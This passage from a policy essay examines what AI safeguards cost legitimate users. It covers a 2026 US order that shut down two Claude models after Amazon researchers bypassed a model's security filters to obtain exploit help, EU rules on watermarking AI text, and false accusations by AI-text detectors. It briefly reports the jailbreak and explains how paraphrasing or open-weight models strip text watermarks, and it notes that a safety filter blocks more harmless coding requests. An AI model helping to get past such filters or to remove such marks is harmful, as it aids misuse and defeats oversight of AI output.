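Anthropic tries to make up for some of these losses. It offers open-source projects free scans by its strongest models, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software. Customers on its Enterprise plan can scan their own code with Mythos 5. A small company with a private product and an ordinary subscription would not qualify for any of these.

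Several security professionals told TechCrunch in July that colleagues were moving to open-weight models, which usually have no identity checks or central monitoring. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, thought the restrictions were pushing law-abiding specialists towards Chinese models such as GLM. Confidentiality is another reason to switch. Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense said his company preferred local models for finding and exploiting flaws because the material never left its own systems. An undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars, so some of these users would avoid a cloud service even if it had no filters.

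Defenders who switch have to pay to run another model and accept any drop in quality. The public may also lose some protection, because a company can't watch for misuse of a model that runs on someone else's computer. Defenders who would have accepted monitoring in exchange for better answers don't get those answers, and their use goes unmonitored.

Critics of the checks add that criminals can use the same open-weight models. Cornelißen cites the FBI as saying that attackers already prefer models without safeguards. This could mean that the filters and identity checks only hinder defenders, or that they have driven attackers to worse tools. Which is closer to the truth depends on how far open-weight models lag behind safeguarded ones at breaking into real systems.

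## The June 2026 order that cut off every user of two models

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5, which the company had released three days earlier, or to Mythos 5, the less restricted version. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. Fable stayed off until 1 July. The shutdown blocked every legitimate user, including Americans the order did not cover, whereas filters and identity checks block only some.

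### From the order to the return

The order followed a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had bypassed some of Fable's security filters and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the findings on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. He spoke to the Treasury Secretary the same day.

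Accounts of the next day differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early on Friday asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence from the Commerce Department before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept working.

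Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress wrote to the department to ask what evidence it had, whether other models could do the same things, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

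On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved US organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the letter allowing this left the controls on Fable in place. On 30 June, after Anthropic built a stricter security filter, the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

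### Why a rule about foreigners affected everyone

US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough, because a German engineer working in Boston also counts as a foreign national.

A company in this position has to weigh what it earns from a user against the risk of a penalty. Write v for the profit from serving one user, q for the chance that the user is a foreign national, and P for the average penalty for serving one. Keeping the user is worthwhile only if

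v > q × P.

Suppose v is $10 and P is $1,000. The company should then cut off anyone with more than a 1% chance of being foreign. If 5% of people logging in from US addresses are foreign nationals and the company can't tell which, it cuts off everyone, including the 95% the rule allows. A US address or bank card doesn't help much, because foreign nationals who live in the country have those too. Raising the penalty makes the company more cautious but doesn't help it tell who is foreign.

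The order was already very broad before Anthropic applied it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that one of the two legal provisions the order cited concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic already barred access from China. The order covered every foreign person, which the law firm calls unprecedented for a rule on those grounds. Checking users' nationality would have let Americans keep access, but a Canadian programmer with no military ties would still have lost it.

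Export licensing also fits this kind of product badly. A seller of machine parts usually knows the buyer, but an AI company may have millions of customers it has never met. Commerce had previously advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export. An essay in the Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, doubts that a person who only reads a model's answers has received the underlying technology.

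### What a nationality check would have cost

Wybitul estimates that an identity check costs under $2. Checking 100 million users would therefore cost up to $200 million, and at five minutes each, it would take about 8 million hours of their time. If that time is valued at $15 an hour, the combined cost is about $3.25 per person. If a check had been ready, it would have been worthwhile for any American who valued having Fable instead of Opus for 18 days at more than $3.25.

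That figure leaves out several large problems. A driving licence usually doesn't show whether its holder is a citizen or a permanent resident, so many people would have needed a passport or similar document, and not everyone has one. The best product in the US government's test of identity checks rejected 10.5% of genuine users at the first attempt, which would be 10.5 million people out of 100 million. Anthropic would also have held, or had access to, a record linking people's names and nationalities to their questions. Foreign intelligence services might still have gained access by using an American's account.

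Business customers would have had more to do. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to find out which employees, contractors and affiliates could reach the models, directly or through other software. A company might have connected Fable to a sales tool or an automated agent that foreign staff used without knowing which model it ran on. Checking one office manager's passport would not have identified those staff.

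The other obstacle was time, because the June order took effect immediately. European regulators had given online shops more than an extra year to start authenticating cardholders. A check that took three weeks to build would have been ready just as the government withdrew the June order.

The 26 June list avoided these problems for Mythos 5 by approving organisations instead of checking individuals. The table compares who would have had access under each arrangement.

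| User | Shutdown for everyone | Nationality check | List of approved organisations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American with a passport | No | Yes, after the check | Only through a listed organisation |
| American without the right documents | No | Not until they get them | Only through a listed organisation |
| Foreign employee of a listed organisation | No | No | Yes |
| Independent user abroad | No | No | No |

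A list works for a model that only a few vetted organisations use, but for Fable it would have excluded nearly everyone again, particularly individuals and small firms.

### Who lost what

As with an ordinary fallback, most customers lost the extra value of Fable over Opus 4.8 and had the trouble of switching. They also saved money, because Fable cost twice as much per token, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5*. A firm that switched a $2,000 job to Opus would have paid $1,000 for the same number of tokens. If Fable's work would have been worth $1,500 more to the firm, it would have lost $500 overall, before counting any disruption.

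The disruption could be worse for someone in the middle of a project. In *Fable 5 Model Not Available*, a thread on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, users and Cursor's staff at first took the shutdown for a technical fault. One customer, who reported spending thousands of dollars a month, did not want to finish a project with any other model. Another had just bought a more expensive plan to use Fable and asked for a refund. These customers had paid Cursor, which had no control over the order either.

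Anthropic reportedly offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, if they cancelled by 20 June. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026), which takes those dates from a Forbes report, points out that a refund on a $20 subscription does nothing for a team whose work depended on the model. It adds that standard business contracts rarely cover government-ordered shutdowns. When Fable returned, subscribers could use it within their plans for fewer days than Anthropic had first offered, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back*. Anthropic later extended that period to 19 July, so it bore some of the cost itself.

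The best-documented business complaint comes from Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. It sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". This probably exaggerates the damage, because a firm asking a court to suspend an order has to argue that its harm is irreparable, and Fable had been available for only three days. But the competitive loss could be real, and Legion would have suffered some of it even with a nationality check, because its Canadian developers would have failed it.

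Foreign staff at Anthropic lost tools they needed for their jobs. An exemption on 26 June restored their access, but only to Mythos 5, and people outside the US had no such exemption. The order also interrupted safety work, because the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing for dangers. A British member of Parliament said hospitals had been piloting Fable, though a pilot could hardly have got far in three days. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and other US agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models. If so, parts of the government that imposed the restriction escaped its effects.

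Nearly 80 security experts protested in an open letter that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. But in the same letter, which Bracy describes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, they wrote that the models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws. Defenders who could do the same work with another model lost little. Fable's filters had already blocked much security work, so organisations using Mythos 5 lost more. Even for them, a two-week gap may have done little harm, because there was already a backlog of unfixed flaws.

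No reliable estimate of the total loss exists. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) quoted a Deutsche Bank analyst who thought it would be bad news for US technology firms if the restriction was "more than a temporary blip". The restriction was temporary, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors now had to consider that the government could remove its best product overnight by sending a letter.

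### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The June letter cited legal powers but did not explain the danger. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, did so the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and imposed the order "reluctantly" when he refused. Sacks argued that any bypass that let people use a cyberweapon had to be serious.

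In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. He said other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

Anthropic replied that less capable public models could do the same things. It later tested this and reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report. It said every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask.

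This is good evidence that the reported bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Attackers might still have been able to extend it to reach abilities that only Mythos-level models had, which would explain why officials treated Fable differently from its competitors, but the government has published no evidence of this. Anthropic also says that government researchers tested the filters from before and after the order and found both extremely strong.

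A weakness in Fable's filters also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which was available only to vetted organisations. One possible reason is that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a source cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their conversations about the bypass. If Chinese access was the main concern, cutting off the suspected organisation would have burdened far fewer people.

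There was a less disruptive option for Fable too. Anthropic could have sent all code-related requests to Opus while it repaired the filter, much as it was already doing with biology. Programmers would have been affected most, and everyone else could have kept using Fable. It's unclear whether the two sides discussed this in the hours before the order.

### Costs that outlasted the order

The new filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Some users complained in July that Fable had become worse at coding, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

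Anthropic did not publish how many more coding requests the filter flagged. For a programmer who used Fable equally every day, losing it for 18 days would affect as many requests as an extra 5% falling back for a year, or an extra 29% for two months. The September version reportedly interrupted security work much less, so the worst of the extra blocking may have lasted about two months. In that case, most programmers probably lost more to the shutdown than to the filter, but those who worked mainly on security-sensitive code could have lost more to the filter.

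OpenAI's customers also faced restrictions. At the government's request, the company first released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, and everyone else had to wait until July.

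## The European duty to mark AI-generated text and images

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer AI systems in Europe to mark the text, images, audio and video those systems produce, so that software can recognise the output as AI-made. The rule is meant to make impersonation, fraud and mass manipulation easier to spot. Unlike the June shutdown, marking doesn't cut off anyone's access to the model. But honest and dishonest work get the same mark, and whoever finds it may draw the wrong conclusion about the person who used the AI.

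### What Article 50 requires

The marking duty falls on providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that providers must also give people a way to detect the marks. Deployers, who use AI systems in their work, must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A large company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

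Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for all its recent models but only partial support for four older ones. Enforcement has barely begun. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), says Poland's AI office, which started work on 28 October, was the first national enforcement body in the EU to be ready. The EU was still writing common technical standards for marking.

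A voluntary Code of Practice, published in June, sets out measures that companies can take to comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The European Commission counted 266 signatories by 18 November, 103 of which had signed the section for providers. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law, and must convince regulators that their own measures are adequate.

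Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) summarises what the Code asks of providers. They have to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Images, audio and video usually need two kinds of mark, such as a watermark and signed metadata (information stored in the file with the content). By 2 February 2027, providers' watermark detectors have to work together, so that people can check content without trying each detector in turn.

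### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random, favouring the likely ones. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where the next word could be "overcast" or "grey" and it hardly matters which. To watermark the text, the software makes such choices using a secret key and the preceding words instead of an ordinary random number.

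Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Raschka's *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works* gives a simplified example with four candidate words.

1. The model gives "gray" a probability of 50%, "overcast" 30%, "gloomy" 15% and "cloudy" 5%.
2. The software combines the key, the last few words and each candidate to produce a random-looking string of ones and zeros. Here "gray" gets 101, "overcast" 010, "gloomy" 001 and "cloudy" 100.
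3. It draws eight entries according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word can enter several times, and pairs them off in a knockout tournament.
4. The first digit decides the first round, with a 1 beating a 0. The second digit decides the second round and the third decides the final. A random draw settles ties.
5. "Gray" meets "overcast" in the final and wins, because its third digit is 1.

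After different words, "gray" would get different digits and might lose, so the method doesn't favour any word in general. But the winning words have more ones than chance would produce. To test a text, someone with the key works out the digits for each word again and takes the average. Ones and zeros are about equally common in unmarked text, so an average well above a half suggests that Claude was involved. The test takes little computation because it doesn't require the original prompt or the language model.

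### Why short, factual and lightly edited texts escape

An even simpler watermark shows why detection depends on the length of the text and on how often more than one word would fit. Suppose each word gets one digit, equally likely to be 1 or 0. Where several words would fit, the software draws two different ones and picks one with a 1 if either has one, so the chosen word has a 1 three times in four. Where only one word will do, as after "2 + 2 =", it has a 1 only half the time.

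If a text has T words and a share f of them are free choices, it will have about fT/4 more ones than unmarked text. The number of ones in unmarked text varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √T/2. The strength of the signal, in standard deviations, is therefore

z = (fT/4) / (√T/2) = f√T / 2.

Suppose the detector reports a mark when z is above 3, which happens by chance in about one in 740 unmarked texts. The shares of free choices in the table are invented.

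| Text | Words | Words that are free choices by the model | Average signal (z) | Usually detected? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short story by the model | 200 | 60% | 4.2 | Yes |
| Its first paragraph | 50 | 60% | 2.1 | No |
| Factual summary by the model | 200 | 20% | 1.4 | No |
| Longer factual summary | 1,000 | 20% | 3.2 | Just over half the time |
| Human essay with a few corrections | 1,000 | 1% | 0.2 | No |

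Halving the share of free choices means the text has to be four times as long to give the same signal. Real detectors use many digits per word and need less text, but they too need more of it when fewer choices are free. Computer code often has to be exact, so it carries less of the watermark, mostly in places such as comments where the wording is free.

The provider can choose how often the detector wrongly flags unmarked text. At a rate of one in 740, a platform that checked a million human-written posts would get about 1,350 false alarms, so it would want a stricter threshold, which would miss more marked text. Companies whose AI-text detectors guess from style, without a key, can also choose a threshold, but they have to estimate its false alarm rate by testing samples of human writing.

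### Text quality and running costs

There is fairly good evidence that watermarking does not make text worse. Google DeepMind used a watermarked version of its Gemini model to answer some users' questions, and found no statistically significant difference from the ordinary version in how often people gave the answers a thumbs up or thumbs down. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Anthropic reports no effect on content, creativity or readability in its own tests.

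Both companies have an interest in this result, and average ratings could hide a small effect on unusual tasks. But the watermark's design is an independent reason to expect little harm, because words still enter the tournament according to the model's own probabilities. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts have rejected claims that watermarks degrade AI writing. The watermark might still make repeated answers to the same question slightly more alike, because its key makes some word choices predictable.

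Watermarking adds no tokens to an answer, and Anthropic says it has a negligible effect on speed and doesn't raise the price. The watermark contains nothing that identifies the user. By comparison, extra authentication for card payments takes every shopper some time. Most people who use a marked model will hardly be affected unless someone misreads the mark.

### Translations carry the mark, but proofreading barely does

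A translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word. If Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words are still the writer's own, so very few can carry the watermark.

Suppose an engineer writes an 800-word letter in Polish and has Claude translate it into English. If 30% of the words are free choices, the formula above gives a signal of about 4.2, which is enough for detection. Another engineer writes a letter of the same length in English, and Claude changes 16 words. Even if all 16 were free choices, the signal would be only about 0.3. Only the translated letter would be detected as AI-generated, even though both engineers decided what their letters said.

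Text written through translation probably carries the mark much more often than text by fluent writers who use AI for corrections. Text from writers who ask Claude to rephrase whole sentences probably falls in between. This is an inference from how the watermark works, and there seems to be no published count of marked texts by the writer's language. Anthropic warns that translated text can carry a mark even if the ideas did not come from Claude. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* makes the same point about press releases that people draft themselves and translate with Claude. Neither reports how often this happens or whether it has harmed anyone.

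EU law doesn't seem to require marks on translations. The European Commission's guidelines list them, along with spelling corrections, among the minor changes that providers don't have to mark. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how regulators are likely to read the law. Anthropic marks translations anyway. A reasonable argument for this is that a cheat could otherwise get an essay in French from another AI system and have Claude turn it into unmarked English.

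The harm to an honest writer depends on who checks the text and what they conclude. Anthropic currently offers its text detector only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, media, researchers and educational institutions, so a university may be able to test an essay when the student who wrote it can't. According to the law firm PLMJ, the Code also restricts less reliable tools, including watermark detection in free-form text, to specialists. One advantage is that cheats can't keep rewording a text until the detector no longer flags it. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Scott Aaronson, who proposed an early form of this kind of watermark in 2022, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

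Even a perfect detector could lead to many false accusations. Suppose a university receives 1,000 essays. It allows AI translation, and 100 students use it. Another 50 break the rules by having Claude write the whole essay, and the rest use little or no AI. The detector finds 150 marked essays, two-thirds of them by honest students. If half the cheats reword their essays thoroughly enough to remove the mark, 125 marked essays remain, 80% of them by honest students.

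Every detection in this example is correct, because Claude produced the words. An honest student becomes a false positive only if the university treats the mark as proof of cheating. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* raises the concern that people will read marks this way while technically skilled users escape suspicion. The university could reduce the risk by asking students to submit their work with a declaration of how they used AI, before anyone runs the detector.

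### Users outside Europe

Anthropic watermarks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit watermarking by region. A novelist in Brazil who uses Claude therefore gets watermarked text because of a European law. OpenAI has taken a narrower approach. *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026) reported in October that the company would mark text and code generated in the EU.

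A regional limit misses text that someone generates elsewhere and then sends to Europe. Raschka relays the argument that a provider can't know where its output will end up, so the only reliable way to comply is to mark everything. He finds this very strict and compares it to stopping a drug maker from selling to American patients because someone might export the drug to Europe. The two companies' choices suggest that the law leaves some room for interpretation. The watermark does little harm to users outside Europe as long as nobody holds it against them.

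Other governments have divided the burden differently. California's law covers images, video and audio but not text, and it applies only to providers with at least a million users. China has required both visible labels and hidden metadata since September 2025. A visible label helps readers who have no detector, but it makes the use of AI obvious to everyone. Users in China can ask for content without the visible label, but the provider has to keep a record of them for at least six months. They therefore give up some privacy to get an unlabelled copy, which Claude's watermark doesn't require.

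### Small developers and open-weight models

As with card authentication, small firms have fewer customers to spread the cost of compliance across. A start-up that modifies another company's model and sells the result under its own name becomes a provider. It can rely on the original developer's watermark, but it must still show that the system complies.

The European Commission says that whether a solution is technically feasible doesn't depend on a particular company's resources. It allows for costs in some narrow cases, and it exempts certain technical systems that businesses use only internally. Small companies also face smaller fines because their limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000. Under the Code, detection has to be free in principle, but a provider with fewer than a million monthly users can charge people who make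 unusually heavy use of an expensive detector.

About half of the organisations that had signed the Code by July were small and recent companies. The Commission presents this as a sign that the Code suits businesses of all sizes. Companies that found compliance too expensive would probably not have signed, so the proportion doesn't show that compliance is cheap. There seems to be no good estimate of what marking costs a small firm.

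Open-source AI systems are exempt from much of the AI Act but not from Article 50. Someone who publishes only a model, not a complete system, doesn't have to mark its output. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reports that the first draft of the Code suggested that open-weight developers build marks into the model during training. Freshfields reports that the final version softened the requirements for models.

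SynthID-Text adds its watermark in the software that chooses the next word, outside the model, so anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, including a fraudster, can leave the watermark out. A small company that sells a chatbot based on such a model still has to mark its output and offer a detector.

### Retouched photographs

AI companies often mark images with Content Credentials, signed metadata that follows the C2PA industry standard. Cameras and photo-editing programs use the same standard to record where a picture came from. Claude's credential records only that Claude made or processed the file. OpenAI uses credentials but also puts SynthID watermarks in the image itself, because metadata can disappear when someone uploads a file or takes a screenshot.

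A photographer who uses AI to retouch a real picture may get a file that records the use of AI. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers don't have to mark minor cropping, small colour adjustments, noise reduction or the removal of dust spots and red-eye. They do have to mark an edit that removes or inserts a person or object and changes the picture's meaning. It's less clear whether they have to mark an edit that removes a litter bin from the background of a wedding photo.

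The mistake can also happen later, when a website turns a record of AI editing into a label that suggests the whole picture is artificial. In 2024, photographers complained that Instagram and Facebook were labelling their retouched photographs "Made with AI". Meta, which owns both, changed the wording to "AI info". The Code now offers separate icons for AI-generated and AI-modified content, although using them is voluntary.

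A wrong label could be especially harmful to news and wildlife photographers, whose pictures are valuable because the scene really happened. Credentials also burden careful people more than forgers, because a photographer who preserves the file's history may get a label, while a forger can strip the metadata by taking a screenshot. A watermark in the image is harder to remove than metadata.

### Who benefits if rewriting removes the mark

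Light editing usually leaves some of a text watermark in place, but replacing every word removes it. Jonas Geiping, who studies watermarks at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, told Search Engine Journal that removing the watermark from a long document would take more than light editing. Another researcher said that heavy paraphrasing can remove watermarks and that free tools had already defeated SynthID in tests. Those tests didn't involve Anthropic's version.

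Raschka expects some publishers of AI-written text to remove the watermark by running the text through a second model on their own computers, which would probably make the writing slightly worse. A large fraud operation could automate this step, so a watermark is unlikely to stop it. Watermarks are more useful against people who don't know about them or don't bother to remove them. They could help a platform estimate how much Claude-written text it hosts, or help a fact-checker trace a fake made by someone careless.

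Even these benefits depend on detectors that people can use. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested the tools of 13 companies that generate images or video and concluded that they needed improvement. The photo-metadata organisation IPTC points out that fact-checkers have to upload a picture separately to each company's system. The Code's requirement for compatible detectors should reduce that work from February 2027. It won't help with content from models that add no marks, so a missing mark will still be weak evidence that a person made something.

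A company that marks its AI-generated text risks losing customers to competitors that don't. By August 2024, OpenAI had had a text watermark ready for about a year, according to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, but the company was divided over releasing it, partly because some ChatGPT users said they would use the product less. A legal duty on all the large providers reduces this risk, though users can still switch to an open-weight model that doesn't mark its text.

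People who want to deceive have the strongest reason to switch models or rewrite the text. If most of them do, a growing share of marked text will come from honest users. In the university example, if all 50 cheats removed the mark or used another model, every essay the detector found would be by a student who had followed the rules.

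## AI-text detectors and wrongly accused writers

When universities and journals have no watermark to check, they use AI-text detectors, which guess from style. The writers they wrongly accuse may never have used AI. Those writers bear the burden without getting any of AI's benefits, whereas a biologist who loses some of Claude's answers still gets the others.

### How detectors work without a key

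The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model reads the text and gives each word a probability, based on the words before it. Perplexity combines the probabilities p₁ to p_N of the N words into one number:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose the model gives four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Their perplexity is about 2.8. If the third word is instead an unusual one with a probability of 1/100, perplexity rises to about 6.3. Text from language models tends to have low perplexity because it is made up mostly of likely words. The detector flags any text whose perplexity is below a threshold. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their text predictable too.

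*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) describes two other approaches. Some detectors use more elaborate comparisons, such as comparing the probabilities that two language models assign to the same text. Others learn the differences between human and AI writing from large collections of both. These methods can pick up more than predictability, but they still rely only on the wording.

A plagiarism checker can show the source a student copied and the date it appeared. Goldbach (2026), who spent a decade building such checkers, points out in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that an AI-text detector gives only a number.

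### The 2023 study of second-language essays

Much of the concern about second-language writers comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91.

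Liang and colleagues then had ChatGPT change the essays' vocabulary. When it made the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the share flagged fell to 12%. When it simplified the American essays, the share rose to 57%. This supports the predictability explanation, because the topics stayed the same.

The sample was small, and all the TOEFL essays came from one Chinese educational forum. Most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The 61% figure is a warning about early detectors, but a university in 2026 can't use it to estimate how often its current detector makes mistakes. Goldbach was still citing it in November 2026 as evidence that detectors fail.

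### What newer tests find

The most useful recent test for universities is Isley, Gaebler and Goel's *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), which studied essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Three of the six admissions cycles came before applicants had ChatGPT, so nearly every flag in those years was a mistake. The commercial detector GPTZero flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of the essays from those years on its strictest setting, and 1.0% to 1.6% on its loosest, which also counted "mixed" and low-confidence results. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of more false positives among international applicants or people who had taken English tests. Applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than many first-year students, so weaker writers could still be at a disadvantage.

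Another commercial detector, Pangram, flagged no more than 0.1% of the same essays when "mixed" results didn't count. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), it was the only tool that could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy. That study used about 2,000 human-written passages, but Chicago Booth lists their genres as blogs, consumer reviews, news, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés, with no student essays.

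Free detectors can be far worse. Park and colleagues tested 13 openly available ones on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. The detectors that directly measure predictability flagged nearly all the manuscripts. Binoculars, which compares two models' probabilities, flagged almost none, and the others flagged between 0.2% and 93%. A detector that flags everything has a threshold unsuited to that kind of text, but a teacher who downloads it may not know that.

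The same study also tested the manuscripts after native speakers had edited them. One detector's false positive rate fell from 17% to 8%, while another's rose from 25% to 32%. A writer therefore can't rely on better English to avoid a false accusation. One author works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts, but the mixed results don't clearly favour its services.

Evidence on disability is limited. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from autism forums and general ones. OpenAI's 2019 detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from autism forums and 1.5% of the others. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to four extra flags per 1,000 posts. Chambers and Kelley also had to guess who was autistic from where they posted, and results from a detector built for GPT-2 are weak evidence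 of how current products perform.

Error rates may also depend on the subject. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested 642 abstracts of published papers. Among abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. Karr and colleagues see this as a sign that detectors behave unevenly across fields, but theologians may just have used AI more. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 152 theology and political science abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and they should have flagged some if they mistook that kind of prose for AI.

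### When AI only polishes the writing

Current commercial detectors rarely flag text that a person wrote without help, but they often flag human writing that AI has polished. Karr and colleagues had an AI model rewrite older abstracts in several ways, then ran the results through a "humaniser", a program that disguises AI writing.

| Version of the 2013–2015 abstracts | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
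| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Original, polished by AI | 64% | 38% |
| New abstract written by AI from the article | 97% | 84% |
| All AI versions, after the humaniser | 1.5% | 4% |

An author who openly uses AI to improve a paragraph is therefore much more likely to be flagged than one who disguises a paragraph written entirely by AI. The polishing here was fairly heavy, since the prompt asked for better prose as well as correct grammar. Whether such a flag is a false positive depends on the institution's rules. The master's programme banned all AI assistance, but many journals allow it.

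A detector that treats all writers equally can still burden second-language writers more if they need AI polishing more often. In *Response to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"*, Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025) report that detectors flagged 75% to 85% of dermatology letters after AI had polished them, whatever the writers' language background. In *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, Du and Koga (2025) object that the study treated writers at American institutions as native speakers, which many are not. In the admissions data, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants in 2025, compared with 39% of domestic applicants.

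In 2023, second-language writers could often avoid being falsely flagged by AI-text detectors if they asked ChatGPT to enrich their vocabulary, but the same edit would probably cause current detectors to falsely flag them.

### From an error rate to a number of students

Suppose a university receives 20,000 honest essays a year. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag 200 of them. The table compares three thresholds when AI wrote another 200 essays and when it wrote another 5,000. The detection rates are invented.

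| False positive rate | Honest essays flagged | AI-written essays detected | Correct flags, if AI wrote 200 | Correct flags, if AI wrote 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 20 | 60% | 86% | 99% |
| 1% | 200 | 80% | 44% | 95% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 95% | 16% | 83% |

At the 1% setting, if AI wrote only 200 essays, a flagged student is more likely to be honest than not. If it wrote 5,000, 95% of flags are correct, but the university still accuses 200 honest students. Critics of detectors often assume that cheating is rare, which may no longer be true. The average accuracy of flags also doesn't help a student whose style resembles AI writing.

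If a detector's mistakes are independent, a student who submits 40 essays over a degree has a one in three chance of at least one false flag at a 1% error rate, and a 4% chance at 0.1%. The mistakes were roughly independent in the admissions data, where each applicant wrote about five essays and the share of applicants with at least one false flag was close to five times the share of essays falsely flagged. If the detector had kept flagging the same few people, the share of applicants would have been much lower.

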